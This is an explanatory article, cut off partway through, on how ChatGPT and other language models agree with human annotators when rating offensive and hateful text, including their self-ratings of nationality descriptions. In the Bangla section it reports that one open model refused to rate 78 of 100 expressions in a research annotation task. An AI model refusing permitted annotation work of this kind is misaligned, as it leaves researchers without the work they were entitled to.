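# ChatGPT as a rater of offensiveness, its own output included, and its agreement with human judgement

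## What does it mean for a chatbot to rate offensiveness?

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by OpenAI. It runs on a large language model, a program that uses patterns in a great deal of text to compute which words are likely to come next. People mostly use it to write and to answer questions, but researchers can also use it to rate text by pasting in a comment, asking how offensive it is, and recording the answer. The model is then an annotator, which is any person or model that assigns labels or scores to texts. Researchers call a language model a judge when it annotates text that a language model wrote. When a model scores its own text, the score is a self-rating.

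Until recently, only people could supply such labels reliably. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023), an early test of using a model instead, lists the drawbacks of human annotation. Annotators have to read threats and racist abuse, and they have to be paid. Because toxic comments are rare, a project must also pay for labels on many harmless comments to find enough toxic ones. A model can do this reading instead, but it has to be tested whether its scores agree with human judgement, and whether they still agree when it rates its own output.

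### One sentence, three ways of asking

Suppose a model is asked to describe the people of an invented country and writes, "People from Velonia are friendly, but they are never on time." The sentence is mild, and readers could reasonably disagree about how offensive it is.

The simplest way to get a score is with a prompt (the text that a user gives the model) such as "How offensive is the following text, from 1, not at all, to 5, extremely? Answer with the number only." The sentence about Velonia follows, and the model replies with a single digit, perhaps a 2. This is direct scoring, because the model rates the text alone on a fixed scale. It is also zero-shot, because the prompt states the task but contains no scored examples. The prompt asks for only a number because a chatbot may otherwise reply with a paragraph on how some readers might take the remark. The model generates the digit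 as it does any other text, by computing a probability for each possible continuation and selecting one. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects something other than the most probable continuation, so the same prompt can yield a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next.

A few-shot prompt adds a few scored examples. The researcher might include "Velonia has many lakes" with a score of 1 and "Velonians are lazy and nobody should hire them" with a score of 5 before the sentence to be rated. The model still outputs one digit, but the examples illustrate both ends of the scale, so its answer may change. The examples don't change the model itself and affect its answers only while they are in the prompt. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, used five examples to cover a 1 to 5 scale when they had 12 models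 rate counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful posts.

In a pairwise comparison, the chatbot picks the less offensive of two texts instead of rating each on a scale. The prompt might give the sentence about Velonia as text A and "People from Velonia are friendly, and they love music" as text B. The chatbot answers with a letter, here presumably B, though some researchers also allow "tie". One comparison gives very little information, and 100 texts make 4,950 possible pairs, so researchers often compare only a selection and compute a ranking from the wins and losses. Some judges favour the text in a particular position, so careful researchers present each pair in both orders.

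One reason to have a judge compare answers directly is that separate scores tend to cluster. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave both members of a pair the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while direct comparison ended in a tie in only 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. When the judge compared the answers in these pairs directly, it nearly always chose one, and it chose correctly 78.5% of the time. It could therefore distinguish many answers that it had scored the same. These were judgements of quality, though, and in a study of counterspeech, Alali and colleagues found neither format consistently better. One of their stronger models did better when they derived its preferences from its separate scores.

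There is also an objection in principle to asking a yes or no question about the offensiveness of a single text. In *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024), the study in which ChatGPT rated its own descriptions of nationalities, Zhu, Wang and Liu say that offensiveness is a matter of degree, which people can establish only by comparing texts.

### Offensive, hateful, toxic, biased

Researchers use several words for objectionable text, and a prompt that uses "toxic" can get a different answer from one that uses "hateful". Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same three definitions that human annotators had received. A comment is hateful if it "expresses hatred towards a targeted group" or aims to demean, humiliate or insult the group's members. It is offensive if it "contains hurtful, derogatory, or obscene comments". It is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would probably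 make readers want to leave the discussion.

The definitions overlap but are not identical. ChatGPT marked "Dumb governor", one of the comments in the study, as offensive and toxic but not hateful, since it insults a single official rather than a group. It marked "Blatant lies show they have zero shame" as toxic only. Human annotators' labels showed a similar overlap. Of 803 comments that a majority of annotators called toxic, a majority also called 622 offensive.

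Offensiveness here means the degree to which a text is likely to hurt, insult or demean its readers or the people it describes. This is slightly broader than the definition above. A text can be offensive without coarse language. For example, a Velonian may well object to the remark about Velonian punctuality, though it contains no rude words.

Bias, which Li and colleagues did not ask about, is a systematic difference in how a text or body of texts portrays different groups of people. It is distinct from offensiveness, because a polite text can still be biased. For example, a model that writes letters of recommendation might call applicants from one country brilliant and those from another diligent. Both words are compliments, so nobody who reads one letter has grounds for complaint. The difference appears only when someone compares a few hundred letters.

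*Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) reports that models scoring countries as places to study, travel or settle, in several languages, tended to give higher scores to countries where the language of the question is spoken. A high score for Japan in Japanese may reflect this bias, but it offends no one. Changing the names in a question can also expose bias. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models take sides between two countries, and when the researchers substituted the participants in some versions, the verdict sometimes shifted sharply.

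A judge that sees one text at a time therefore cannot detect this kind of bias, however good it is. A thousand texts could each be rated 1 for offensiveness and still, taken together, treat nationalities very unequally. Conversely, "Dumb governor" is offensive, but by itself it is no evidence that its author treats any group worse than another.

### Human labels as a reference

Researchers check a model's scores by comparing them with labels from people, which are closer to the result of a vote than to a thermometer reading.

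In the data that Li and colleagues used, five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, had judged each of 3,481 comments on political news. The researchers used the majority label as the reference answer, so a comment counted as offensive if at least three workers called it offensive. A breakdown of the votes lists 858 comments as offensive by this rule. All five workers agreed on only 214 of these, and 319 were decided by three votes to two. The majority label doesn't record this difference, so a model that rates one of the 319 as not offensive is marked wrong, even though two of the five workers gave the same answer.

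Such splits are common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the individual votes in HateXplain, a widely used collection in which three people labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the posts meant for training classifiers. Among the posts meant for testing them, they disagreed on 67.9% of those that the majority labelled offensive and 35.5% of those it labelled normal. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that annotators agreed fully on 42% of the items in MD-Agreement, another collection of offensive language.

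Carelessness among annotators, who work fast for little money, does not seem to explain all of this disagreement. In HateXplain, annotators also highlighted the words that had led them to their label. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts on which annotators were divided between "hateful" and "offensive", and found pairs who had highlighted exactly the same words but chosen different labels. These annotators had evidently read the post but drew the line between the two labels in different places. The researchers concede that with three votes per post they cannot rule out some error as well.

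Vague instructions also cause raters to disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated 14 classification tasks from political science, serving as the human coders themselves. When they made the coding rules for one task more explicit, their agreement with each other rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also argue that no rule will determine how to label some texts, because those texts have no single right label.

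Researchers can keep the annotators' votes instead of reducing them to a majority label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes classifiers that learn from the share of annotators who chose each label, or from each annotator separately. But when Muhumuza and colleagues trained classifiers in both ways, neither did better on disputed posts than a classifier trained on majority labels.

### Four measures of agreement

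The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is common. If people have labelled 80 of 100 texts inoffensive and 20 offensive, an annotator that labels every text inoffensive agrees with them 80 per cent of the time, even though it identifies none of the offensive texts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

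κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. For the constant annotator, Po is 0.80. People label 80% of the texts "inoffensive" and the constant annotator labels all of them that way, so by chance they would agree on "inoffensive" in 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.80 of cases. They would agree on "offensive" in 0.20 × 0 = 0 of cases. Pe is therefore also 0.80, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.

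An annotator that does read the texts, though not very well, might flag 10 of the 20 offensive texts and wrongly flag 10 of the 80 inoffensive ones. It too would agree with people on 80 texts, but chance agreement would be 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, so kappa would be 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

| | Constant annotator | Imperfect annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive texts flagged | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
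| Inoffensive texts flagged | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
| F1 for "offensive" | 0 | 0.50 |

Four of the 12 models that Alali and colleagues tested were constant annotators in 47 of their 48 test set-ups, where they gave every reply a score of 1 and had a kappa of exactly 0.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is very rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 2 texts out of 100, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the texts, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of programming agents, attributes several of its zero and negative kappas to this effect. A variant called PABAK avoids the problem by assuming a fixed chance level of 50% for two labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports PABAK instead of kappa because its samples are deliberately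 unbalanced. The drawback is that the constant annotator above would get a PABAK of 0.60. Kappa also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake, so an annotator that misses insults can have the same kappa as one that flags many harmless texts.

F1 concentrates on one label, usually the one of interest. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are offensive according to people, with recall, the share of offensive texts that the annotator flagged:

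F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The imperfect annotator has a precision and a recall of 0.50, so its F1 is also 0.50. The constant annotator has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero. F1 leaves out the inoffensive texts that an annotator labelled correctly. It also depends on which label it is calculated for, and the constant annotator's F1 for the label "inoffensive" is 0.89.

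The fourth measure, rank correlation, applies to scores on a scale. It compares the order in which two annotators place the texts, and the most common version is Spearman's ρ. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a person scores four texts 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is 1, although the two never give the same score. This is harmless if the scores are only used to find the worst texts, but it matters if every text scored 4 or higher is removed, because the person's scores would remove two texts and the model's only one.

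A model's ratings can correlate with human ratings without closely matching them. When rating the aggressiveness of counterspeech, one model tested by Alali and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.43 with experts but a kappa of only 0.07, even though their version of kappa gave partial credit for near misses. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) also cites work in which a judge's correlation with people looked artificially high when the people were unsure of their own labels.

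### Who agrees with whom

A sentence such as "the model's ratings were 95% consistent" can mean quite different things, depending on what the researchers compared.

Researchers may have compared the model with itself by asking it the same question several times. This measures self-consistency, which is different from self-rating because the text can be by any writer. Self-consistency is usually high, but it doesn't show that the answers are right. Li and colleagues measured 0.90 to 0.98 for ChatGPT on a statistic related to kappa, while the model matched the human majority on only about 80% of comments. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. One of the steadiest, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for repeatability, but it tended to favour one position. Its choices between the first and second answer were 19 percentage points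 away from an even split, although the researchers had shown every pair in both orders. Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory, which distinguishes reliability, the steadiness of a measurement, from validity, whether it captures what it is supposed to capture.

A comparison of the model with people comes closer to validity. Its result is hard to read, though, without a comparison of people with each other. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked American Democrats, Republicans and Independents whether comments on political news videos offended them. The best agreement between any two of the groups, Democrats and Independents, was a kappa of 0.43. A model with a kappa of 0.40 against one group would be doing about as well as another group of voters. On a task where people reach 0.90 among themselves,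 the same figure would be poor. (The automatic classifiers in that study did worse than any pair of human groups.)

Models often agree more with human coders on tasks where the coders agree more with each other. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three coders on political-science tasks. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models had agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, agreement among the coders fell to 0.28, and the same 12 models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The coders had no training for the tasks, so a practised team might have set a higher standard, and none of the tasks concerned offensiveness.

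Agreement among several models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. In the counterspeech study of Alali and colleagues, two models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 on which of two replies was more coherent, but neither model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.21. People can also agree with each other and be wrong. Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked their annotators to guess what members of the other political groups would find offensive. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other most when guessing for Republicans, but both guessed badly.

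## How well does it match people on text that people wrote?

A model that misjudges its own text may misjudge text in general, so its accuracy on text that people wrote is the baseline for assessing its self-ratings. If it misses a third of the insults in people's posts and a third of those in its own output, it shows no special leniency toward its own text.

### The first tests, in 2023

Researchers began testing ChatGPT on hate speech within weeks of its release by OpenAI in November 2022. For *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) took 795 tweets from LatentHatred, a collection of tweets that express hatred by implication. They asked ChatGPT three times whether each tweet was implicitly hateful, using a new conversation each time and requesting a yes or no with a one-sentence explanation. They scored a yes as +1, a no as −1 and anything else as 0, then classified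 the tweet as hateful if the average was above zero, not hateful if it was below zero, and uncertain if it was zero. One tweet was a question about whether "identitarianism" was a more viable option than the alt-right label. ChatGPT said once that it was unclear whether the tweet was hateful, once that it was and once that it wasn't, so the tweet was classified as uncertain.

ChatGPT classified 636 of the tweets as hateful (80%), 146 as not hateful, and 13 as uncertain. Every tweet in the sample was already labelled "hateful", so the 80% is a recall (also called sensitivity), and a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Recall means little without specificity, the share of inoffensive texts that the annotator labels as inoffensive. Specificity cannot be measured here because the sample has no harmless tweets.

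The researchers then asked crowd workers about the 159 tweets where ChatGPT had disagreed with the original label. Three workers judged each tweet, and their average was −0.41 on the same scale from −1 to +1, so they tended to agree with ChatGPT. The average fell to −0.52 when the tweet came with ChatGPT's explanation, but rose to +0.29 when it came with the explanation that a person had written for the original collection. The workers saw only the disputed tweets, and they might have called many of the other 636 harmless too, since an implication is hard to catch in a single tweet without context. The result shows that the original labels were open to dispute, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT was right.

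Most comments in Li and colleagues' sample were harmless, so their results show both false positives and false negatives. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on their 3,481 comments at temperature 0. The table gives the results for a prompt that included the definition and asked for a yes or no without explanation. The kappas and the row for the constant annotator are calculated from the published precision, recall and label counts.

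| | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments to which the majority gave this label | 12% | 25% | 23% |
| ChatGPT's agreement with the majority | 87% | 82% | 75% |
| Agreement of an annotator that always answers no | 88% | 75% | 77% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Kappa | about 0.32 | about 0.49 | about 0.44 |

The overall figure of about 80% doesn't show how ChatGPT's errors differed between "hateful" and "toxic". Its percentage was highest for "hateful", but its kappa was lowest there, and an annotator that never flagged anything would have scored a slightly higher percentage. ChatGPT found only a third of the comments that the majority called hateful. It found most of the toxic comments, but more than half of the comments it flagged as toxic were ones the majority had not flagged. When the prompt also asked for an explanation,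 it called 1,583 comments toxic, about twice as many as the crowd workers had.

ChatGPT and the crowd workers disagreed partly about how toxic a comment had to be to count as "toxic". In another version of the test, ChatGPT gave a probability that a comment was toxic, and the researchers tried cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9. Agreement with the crowd workers kept improving as the cut-off rose, whereas for "hateful" and "offensive" a cut-off of about 0.7 was already among the best. A model can therefore rank comments sensibly and still label far too many of them toxic.

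ChatGPT's strictness also depended on how the prompt was worded. When the researchers used the wording shown to the crowd workers, ChatGPT gave no clear answer about offensiveness for 850 comments, nearly a quarter of the total. Among the rest, it found 85% of the offensive comments, but only 55% of the comments it flagged were offensive.

People also disagree about where "offensive" ends and "hateful" begins, which partly explains the weak result for "hateful". Muhumuza and colleagues traced 42.6% of the annotator disagreement in HateXplain to that distinction.

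Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, compared the chatbot with the best available specialised systems on 25 language tasks, four of which concerned offensiveness. In one of the four, ChatGPT labelled 1,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as aggressive or not aggressive. The average of its F1 scores for the two labels was 69.1%, against 74.5% for a classifier trained on such comments. In another, with labels such as hostile, dismissive and condescending, it scored 45.2% against 51.0%. In relative terms, ChatGPT fell short of the specialised systems by 7% on aggression and 11% on the task with several labels, compared with an average of 25.5% over all the tasks.

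In the other two tasks, ChatGPT saw three comments with one annotator's labels and had to predict how that person would label another. It scored 72.6% on aggression and 54.0% on the other set of labels. The specialised systems scored 81.0% and 70.9%, a larger lead than they had when predicting the majority's label.

ChatGPT's agreement with people on the aggression task may be inflated. The researchers thought it highly probable that OpenAI had used this public collection in training, and a model trained on the answers can reproduce them without judging the text. This problem affects any test that uses old public data.

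Nearly all of ChatGPT's mistakes about aggression were false alarms. It disagreed with the majority on 218 of 987 usable comments. The paper's text implies that ChatGPT missed 207 aggressive comments and raised 11 false alarms, but the two numbers must have been swapped. A random sample of that size from this collection would contain only about 140 aggressive ones, and the published F1 fits 207 false alarms and 11 misses.

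Some of ChatGPT's false alarms were arguably correct. A psychologist and a linguist, both experienced annotators, reviewed 100 of the disagreements about aggression. They accepted only the human label in 48 cases, only ChatGPT's in 31, and both in 21. In 100 disagreements from the task with several labels, they accepted only the human label in 19 cases and only ChatGPT's in 57. Where only ChatGPT was right, the human annotators had mostly failed to flag something hostile. If the proportions for aggression hold for all 218 disagreements, and if people and ChatGPT were right wherever they agreed, ChatGPT gave an acceptable answer on about 89% of the comments instead of 78%.

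### Later models and a human standard

The 2023 tests give little evidence of how well one person would have done in ChatGPT's place, but *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. It used five collections of posts, three on offensiveness and two on hate speech, with 219,359 individual human ratings in total. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the same questions as the human annotators and added a short explanation.

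The researchers averaged the human ratings of each post and compared these averages with the model's scores using Pearson's r. This correlation uses the scores themselves, not only their order. Like rank correlation, it doesn't change if the model rates every post higher or lower by the same amount. The values ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the model and the collection of posts.

The human standard was how well each annotator's ratings correlated with the average of the other annotators' ratings of the same posts. The models did better than the typical annotator in three of the five collections and came close in the other two.

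This is a real achievement, but it is easier than it sounds. One person's ratings reflect that person's tastes and mistakes, which largely cancel out in an average, so a model that gives middling scores has an advantage when the target is an average. The combined score of three or five annotators would also follow the group more closely than the single annotator used for comparison. The models gave the same label as an individual annotator in about 60% of cases, which is more modest agreement than the correlations suggest.

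Tests on related tasks give some indication of how well OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards agree with people. *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with two people on a detailed linguistic labelling task. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78, and the model agreed with each of them at 0.60, so it was clearly worse than a second person would have been. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), GPT-5 and one human annotator labelled 110 surveillance-related prompts. They agreed on 84.5% when the model had a "conservative" version of the instructions and on 92.7% when it had the other version. GPT-5 was more permissive than the annotator in 13 of the 17 disagreements under the conservative instructions and in 6 of the 8 under the others. ChatGPT did the reverse with aggressive comments in 2023, but the tasks are too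 different to establish a trend.

*From Triage to Impact* (2026) studies hate speech in Persian posts, with annotations from Google's Gemini. The model's labels for the tactic used in a hateful post matched human labels with an F1 of 90.1%, while the human annotators matched each other at 74.9%. People agreed better on other parts of the task. Their kappa was 0.74 for the initial sorting of posts and 0.82 for severity, where the measure accounted for how far apart two ratings were. However, they chose exactly the same severity level only 62% of the time.

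### Which people does it match?

Good agreement with people on average can hide differences between groups. In *Aligning with Whom?*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences using POPQUORN, in which 262 Americans, recruited by quota to roughly resemble the US population, rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues averaged the ratings separately for women, men, and white, Black and Asian annotators, and compared each group's averages with the scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2. The models' scores correlated slightly better with women's ratings than with men's, and consistently better with white annotators' ratings than with Black or Asian annotators'.

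The researchers also tried to correct this by naming a group in the prompt, as in "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" This reduced agreement with the named group, minimally for men and women but sharply for Black and Asian annotators, whom the models had already matched least well.

Alipour and colleagues repeated the comparison on all five of their collections, and most of the pattern fell apart. The models were closer to women in four collections and closer to men in the fifth. In POPQUORN, the difference between women and men changed sign depending on which posts entered the calculation. Hispanic annotators came slightly ahead of white annotators in one collection and behind them in two others. Only one difference pointed the same way everywhere, the one between Black and white annotators. These are the correlations for GPT-4o mini:

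| Collection | With Black annotators' average | With white annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Some of these gaps look large, but several things can produce a gap even if a model has no leaning towards anybody.

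One is the size of the group. In the last four collections of the table, Black annotators gave between 4% and 13% of the ratings and white annotators between 62% and 83%. A post may then have eight ratings from white annotators and one from a Black annotator, and the average of eight is much steadier than a single rating. Suppose that half the variance in individual ratings comes from an opinion that everyone shares and half from random variation. A model that predicted the shared opinion perfectly would correlate at 0.94 with an average of eight ratings but only 0.71 with a single one, so the table would show a wide gap between two groups with the same opinions.

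The difficulty of the texts can have a similar effect. On clear texts, where 95% of people choose the same label, a model that always gives the majority label agrees with 95% of individual ratings. On contested texts, where people split 60 to 40, it agrees with 60%, the highest rate possible. If 80% of the texts one group rated were clear, the model would agree with 88% of that group's ratings. If only 40% of another group's texts were clear, it would agree with 74%. The model would seem to favour the first group, even though both groups would answer the same way on any given text.

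Disagreement within a group also affects how often a model matches its members. If five annotators from one group all rate a comment 3, and five from another rate it 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, both groups average 3. A model that answers 3 matches all five annotators in the first group but only one in the second. This difference comes from the second group's lack of a common view, not from a bias toward the first group.

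Some annotators are stricter than others. A model that tends to call things offensive will agree more with the strict ones, and a small group may include several of them by chance.

Alipour and colleagues tested how much such factors explain. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The outcome here was whether the model gave exactly the same label as an individual annotator. Because the regression works with single ratings, the unequal size of the groups' averages no longer distorts the result. With only gender, ethnicity and the collection as factors, the regression explained almost nothing, with a fit of 0.015 out of a maximum of 1. Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's strictness, the annotator's agreement with others of the same gender or ethnicity, and the label itself raised the fit to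 0.213. Each added factor had an effect in the expected direction, and the label and the difficulty of the text had by far the largest effects.

The gap between Black and white annotators grew somewhat, with the coefficient going from −0.071 to −0.118. If a model agrees with 60% of white annotators' ratings, the second coefficient corresponds to agreement with about 57% of Black annotators' ratings, other things being equal. That difference is much smaller than the correlations in the table suggest. Agreement had been higher with women, but in the regression it was very slightly higher with men.

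Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion by a similar method. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B label POPQUORN's Reddit comments, a set of emails that people had rated for politeness, and two sets of comments labelled for toxicity. They gave each model three differently worded prompts, so each text received nine model labels, and compared more than 75,000 of these labels with those of individual annotators.

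Brown and colleagues measured disagreement among people by entropy, which is 0 when all annotators choose the same label and, in the version they used, 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all the labels. Entropy predicted a model's agreement with an annotator far better than any other factor. The choice of model was the next best predictor, and the wording of the prompt had a smaller and less regular effect. The annotators' demographics had weak and inconsistent effects. The models agreed more often with white annotators on POPQUORN's comments, but more often with non-white annotators on the toxicity labels from NLPositionality. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over another were all between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no preference. They concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

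Both studies find that contested texts account for most of the variation and that demographic differences amount to a few percentage points per rating. They disagree on whether those differences are consistent, and the way they grouped annotators may explain much of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues divided people into white and non-white. In NLPositionality, Alipour and colleagues found GPT-4o mini about as close to Asian annotators (0.65) as to white ones (0.66), and much further from Black annotators (0.41). Asian annotators supplied nearly three times as many ratings as Black annotators, so a combined "non-white" category could easily conceal the gap. Brown and colleagues also asked their models about toxicity, whereas the human annotators in that collection had answered a narrower question about hate speech.

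Statistical adjustment can remove part of the difference in perception that the researchers wanted to measure. If Black readers recognise an insult that other readers miss, the ratings for that text will be split, and the regression will count the text as difficult and correct for that difficulty. For a Black reader whose judgement the model fails to match, it makes little difference whether the cause is the model's leaning or how the texts were distributed.

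This evidence does not support a general claim that models rate like white women. That claim rests on POPQUORN, where only 65 of the 262 annotators were not white, and the part about women does not hold in other collections. There is better evidence that models match Black annotators less well. This pattern appears in five collections and remains after the adjustments, though the difference per rating is small.

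### Bangla

All the demographic studies used English. Models have more trouble understanding the words in languages with less training data, whichever group's standards they apply. Two studies from 2026 tested this in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh.

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students labelled each comment by majority vote as offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. Then 17 models labelled the same comments without being shown examples. Each prompt gave the model an identity, such as a woman, a Muslim or a journalist.

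According to the study's tables, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.24 with the human labels, depending on the identity. GPT-4o mini reached 0.56 to 0.68, and Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the steadier models, reached 0.74 to 0.77. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.67 to 0.70, so size was a poor guide to agreement. The F1 scores were far lower, mostly below 0.47 even for the better models. A model can have a high kappa and a low F1 if it handles the common labels well, here mainly "not hateful", but fails on the rare ones. These figures should be treated with some caution because the paper contradicts itself in places. For GPT-4o mini in the role of a politician, the text gives a kappa of 0.42 and the table gives 0.60.

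The researchers had 55 people label 100 of the comments and based a standard for the models on the spread of the answers. To meet it, a model needed an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85, and its labels could differ by no more than 5% when the prompt gave it a different identity. No model met this standard. GPT-3.5 Turbo was especially unstable. Its labels for the same comments differed by 31% between prompts that called it a journalist and prompts that called it "not a journalist".

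In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026), five native speakers rated 100 Bangla insults from 1 to 5 and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and the much newer Qwen 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then rated the same insults. The speakers' average rating was 2.99 and the models' was 3.88. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was about 0.60.

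| Model | Expressions rated | Average score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 4.20 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 4.14 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 100 | 3.96 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 100 | 3.45 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22 | 2.86 | 0.19 |

The newer models were no better than GPT-4o mini at ranking the expressions, although Qwen came closest to the human average among the four models that rated all 100. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused to rate 78 of the expressions, and the few scores it gave bore little relation to the speakers' scores.

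Subtracting 0.9 from every score would not correct the models' ratings, because they were too harsh on some expressions and too lenient on others. They gave an average of 4.5 to a phrase that means roughly "go trip and fall", which speakers had given the lowest possible score, 1. One graphic threat got the highest score, 5, from speakers but an average of 3 from the models, a quarter of which did not mark it as offensive at all. Habib and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' reliance on individual crude words, which mild Bangla idioms often contain and serious threats may lack. All 100 expressions were insults, which the models saw without a surrounding sentence, so the test does not show how often they would flag ordinary Bangla. The models recognised the insults as offensive in 89% of the cases they answered, but their scores were a poor guide to which insults were worst.

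## What happened when ChatGPT rated its own descriptions of nationalities?

In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 agreed only moderately with people about comments that people had written. That same year, Zhu, Wang and Liu tested its agreement with people on texts it had written itself, and published the results in May 2024 as *Quite Good, but Not Enough*. According to the abstract, ChatGPT rated its own texts neutral, yet showed "consistent self-awareness about nationality bias" in them. These findings seem to conflict, but the first came from direct scoring and the second from pairwise comparison.

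### The texts

In May 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5 three questions about the people of 195 countries (the 193 members of the United Nations, the Vatican and Palestine), in Chinese and in English. The English questions were "What stereotypes do people have about X people?", "What do we know about X people?" and "What are the strengths and weaknesses of X people?" They asked each question once at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9), which produced 4,680 texts. The English texts averaged 129 words and the Chinese ones 244 characters.

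Many of these texts combine several answers. The researchers asked every question twice and added the second answer to the first if it differed enough. They did the same for peoples with more than one name, such as "Afghan" and "Afghanistani". A country with two names for its people could therefore have a longer list of stereotypes than a country with one, which might affect its rating.

The researchers then masked the names of nationalities, so that annotators would judge the text and not the country. The masking was imperfect. One text links its subject to the origins of the Taliban, which leaves little doubt that it is about Afghans.

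How negative a text was depended heavily on the question. A program that labels how favourably a text presents a group marked 76% to 78% of the English answers about stereotypes as negative, depending on the temperature, but only 1% to 5% of the English answers to "What do we know about X people?" Even the answers about stereotypes were seldom hateful according to an automatic detector, which gave them an average score of 0.04 or less on a scale where 1 means hate speech. Texts by the older model GPT-2, which had responded to a different prompt, averaged 0.11.

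ChatGPT rated only answers to the question about stereotypes. It directly scored the 780 Chinese answers, a sixth of the whole collection. The pairwise comparisons covered those answers and the 780 English ones. Human annotators read only the Chinese answers.

These texts report stereotypes because the prompt asked for them. The Chinese text about Americans begins with what people commonly think of them and ends with a warning that the stereotype does not fit everyone. "Neutral" is a defensible rating for such a report, though a reader may find it offensive. The experiment did not test how ChatGPT would rate a text in which it insulted a nationality in its own voice.

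ChatGPT rated the texts between August and October 2023. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 in June, so the model that rated the texts may not have been exactly the one that wrote them.

### Scores from 1 to 5

In the direct-scoring task, ChatGPT rated each text from 1 (friendliest) to 5 (most offensive), with 3 as neutral. With a zero-shot prompt, it gave most of the 780 texts a 3. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT could recognise only a little of its own hate speech, since otherwise it would not have produced such text. This inference is doubtful because a language model does not normally rate its text before the user sees it, so it can write something that it would call offensive if asked.

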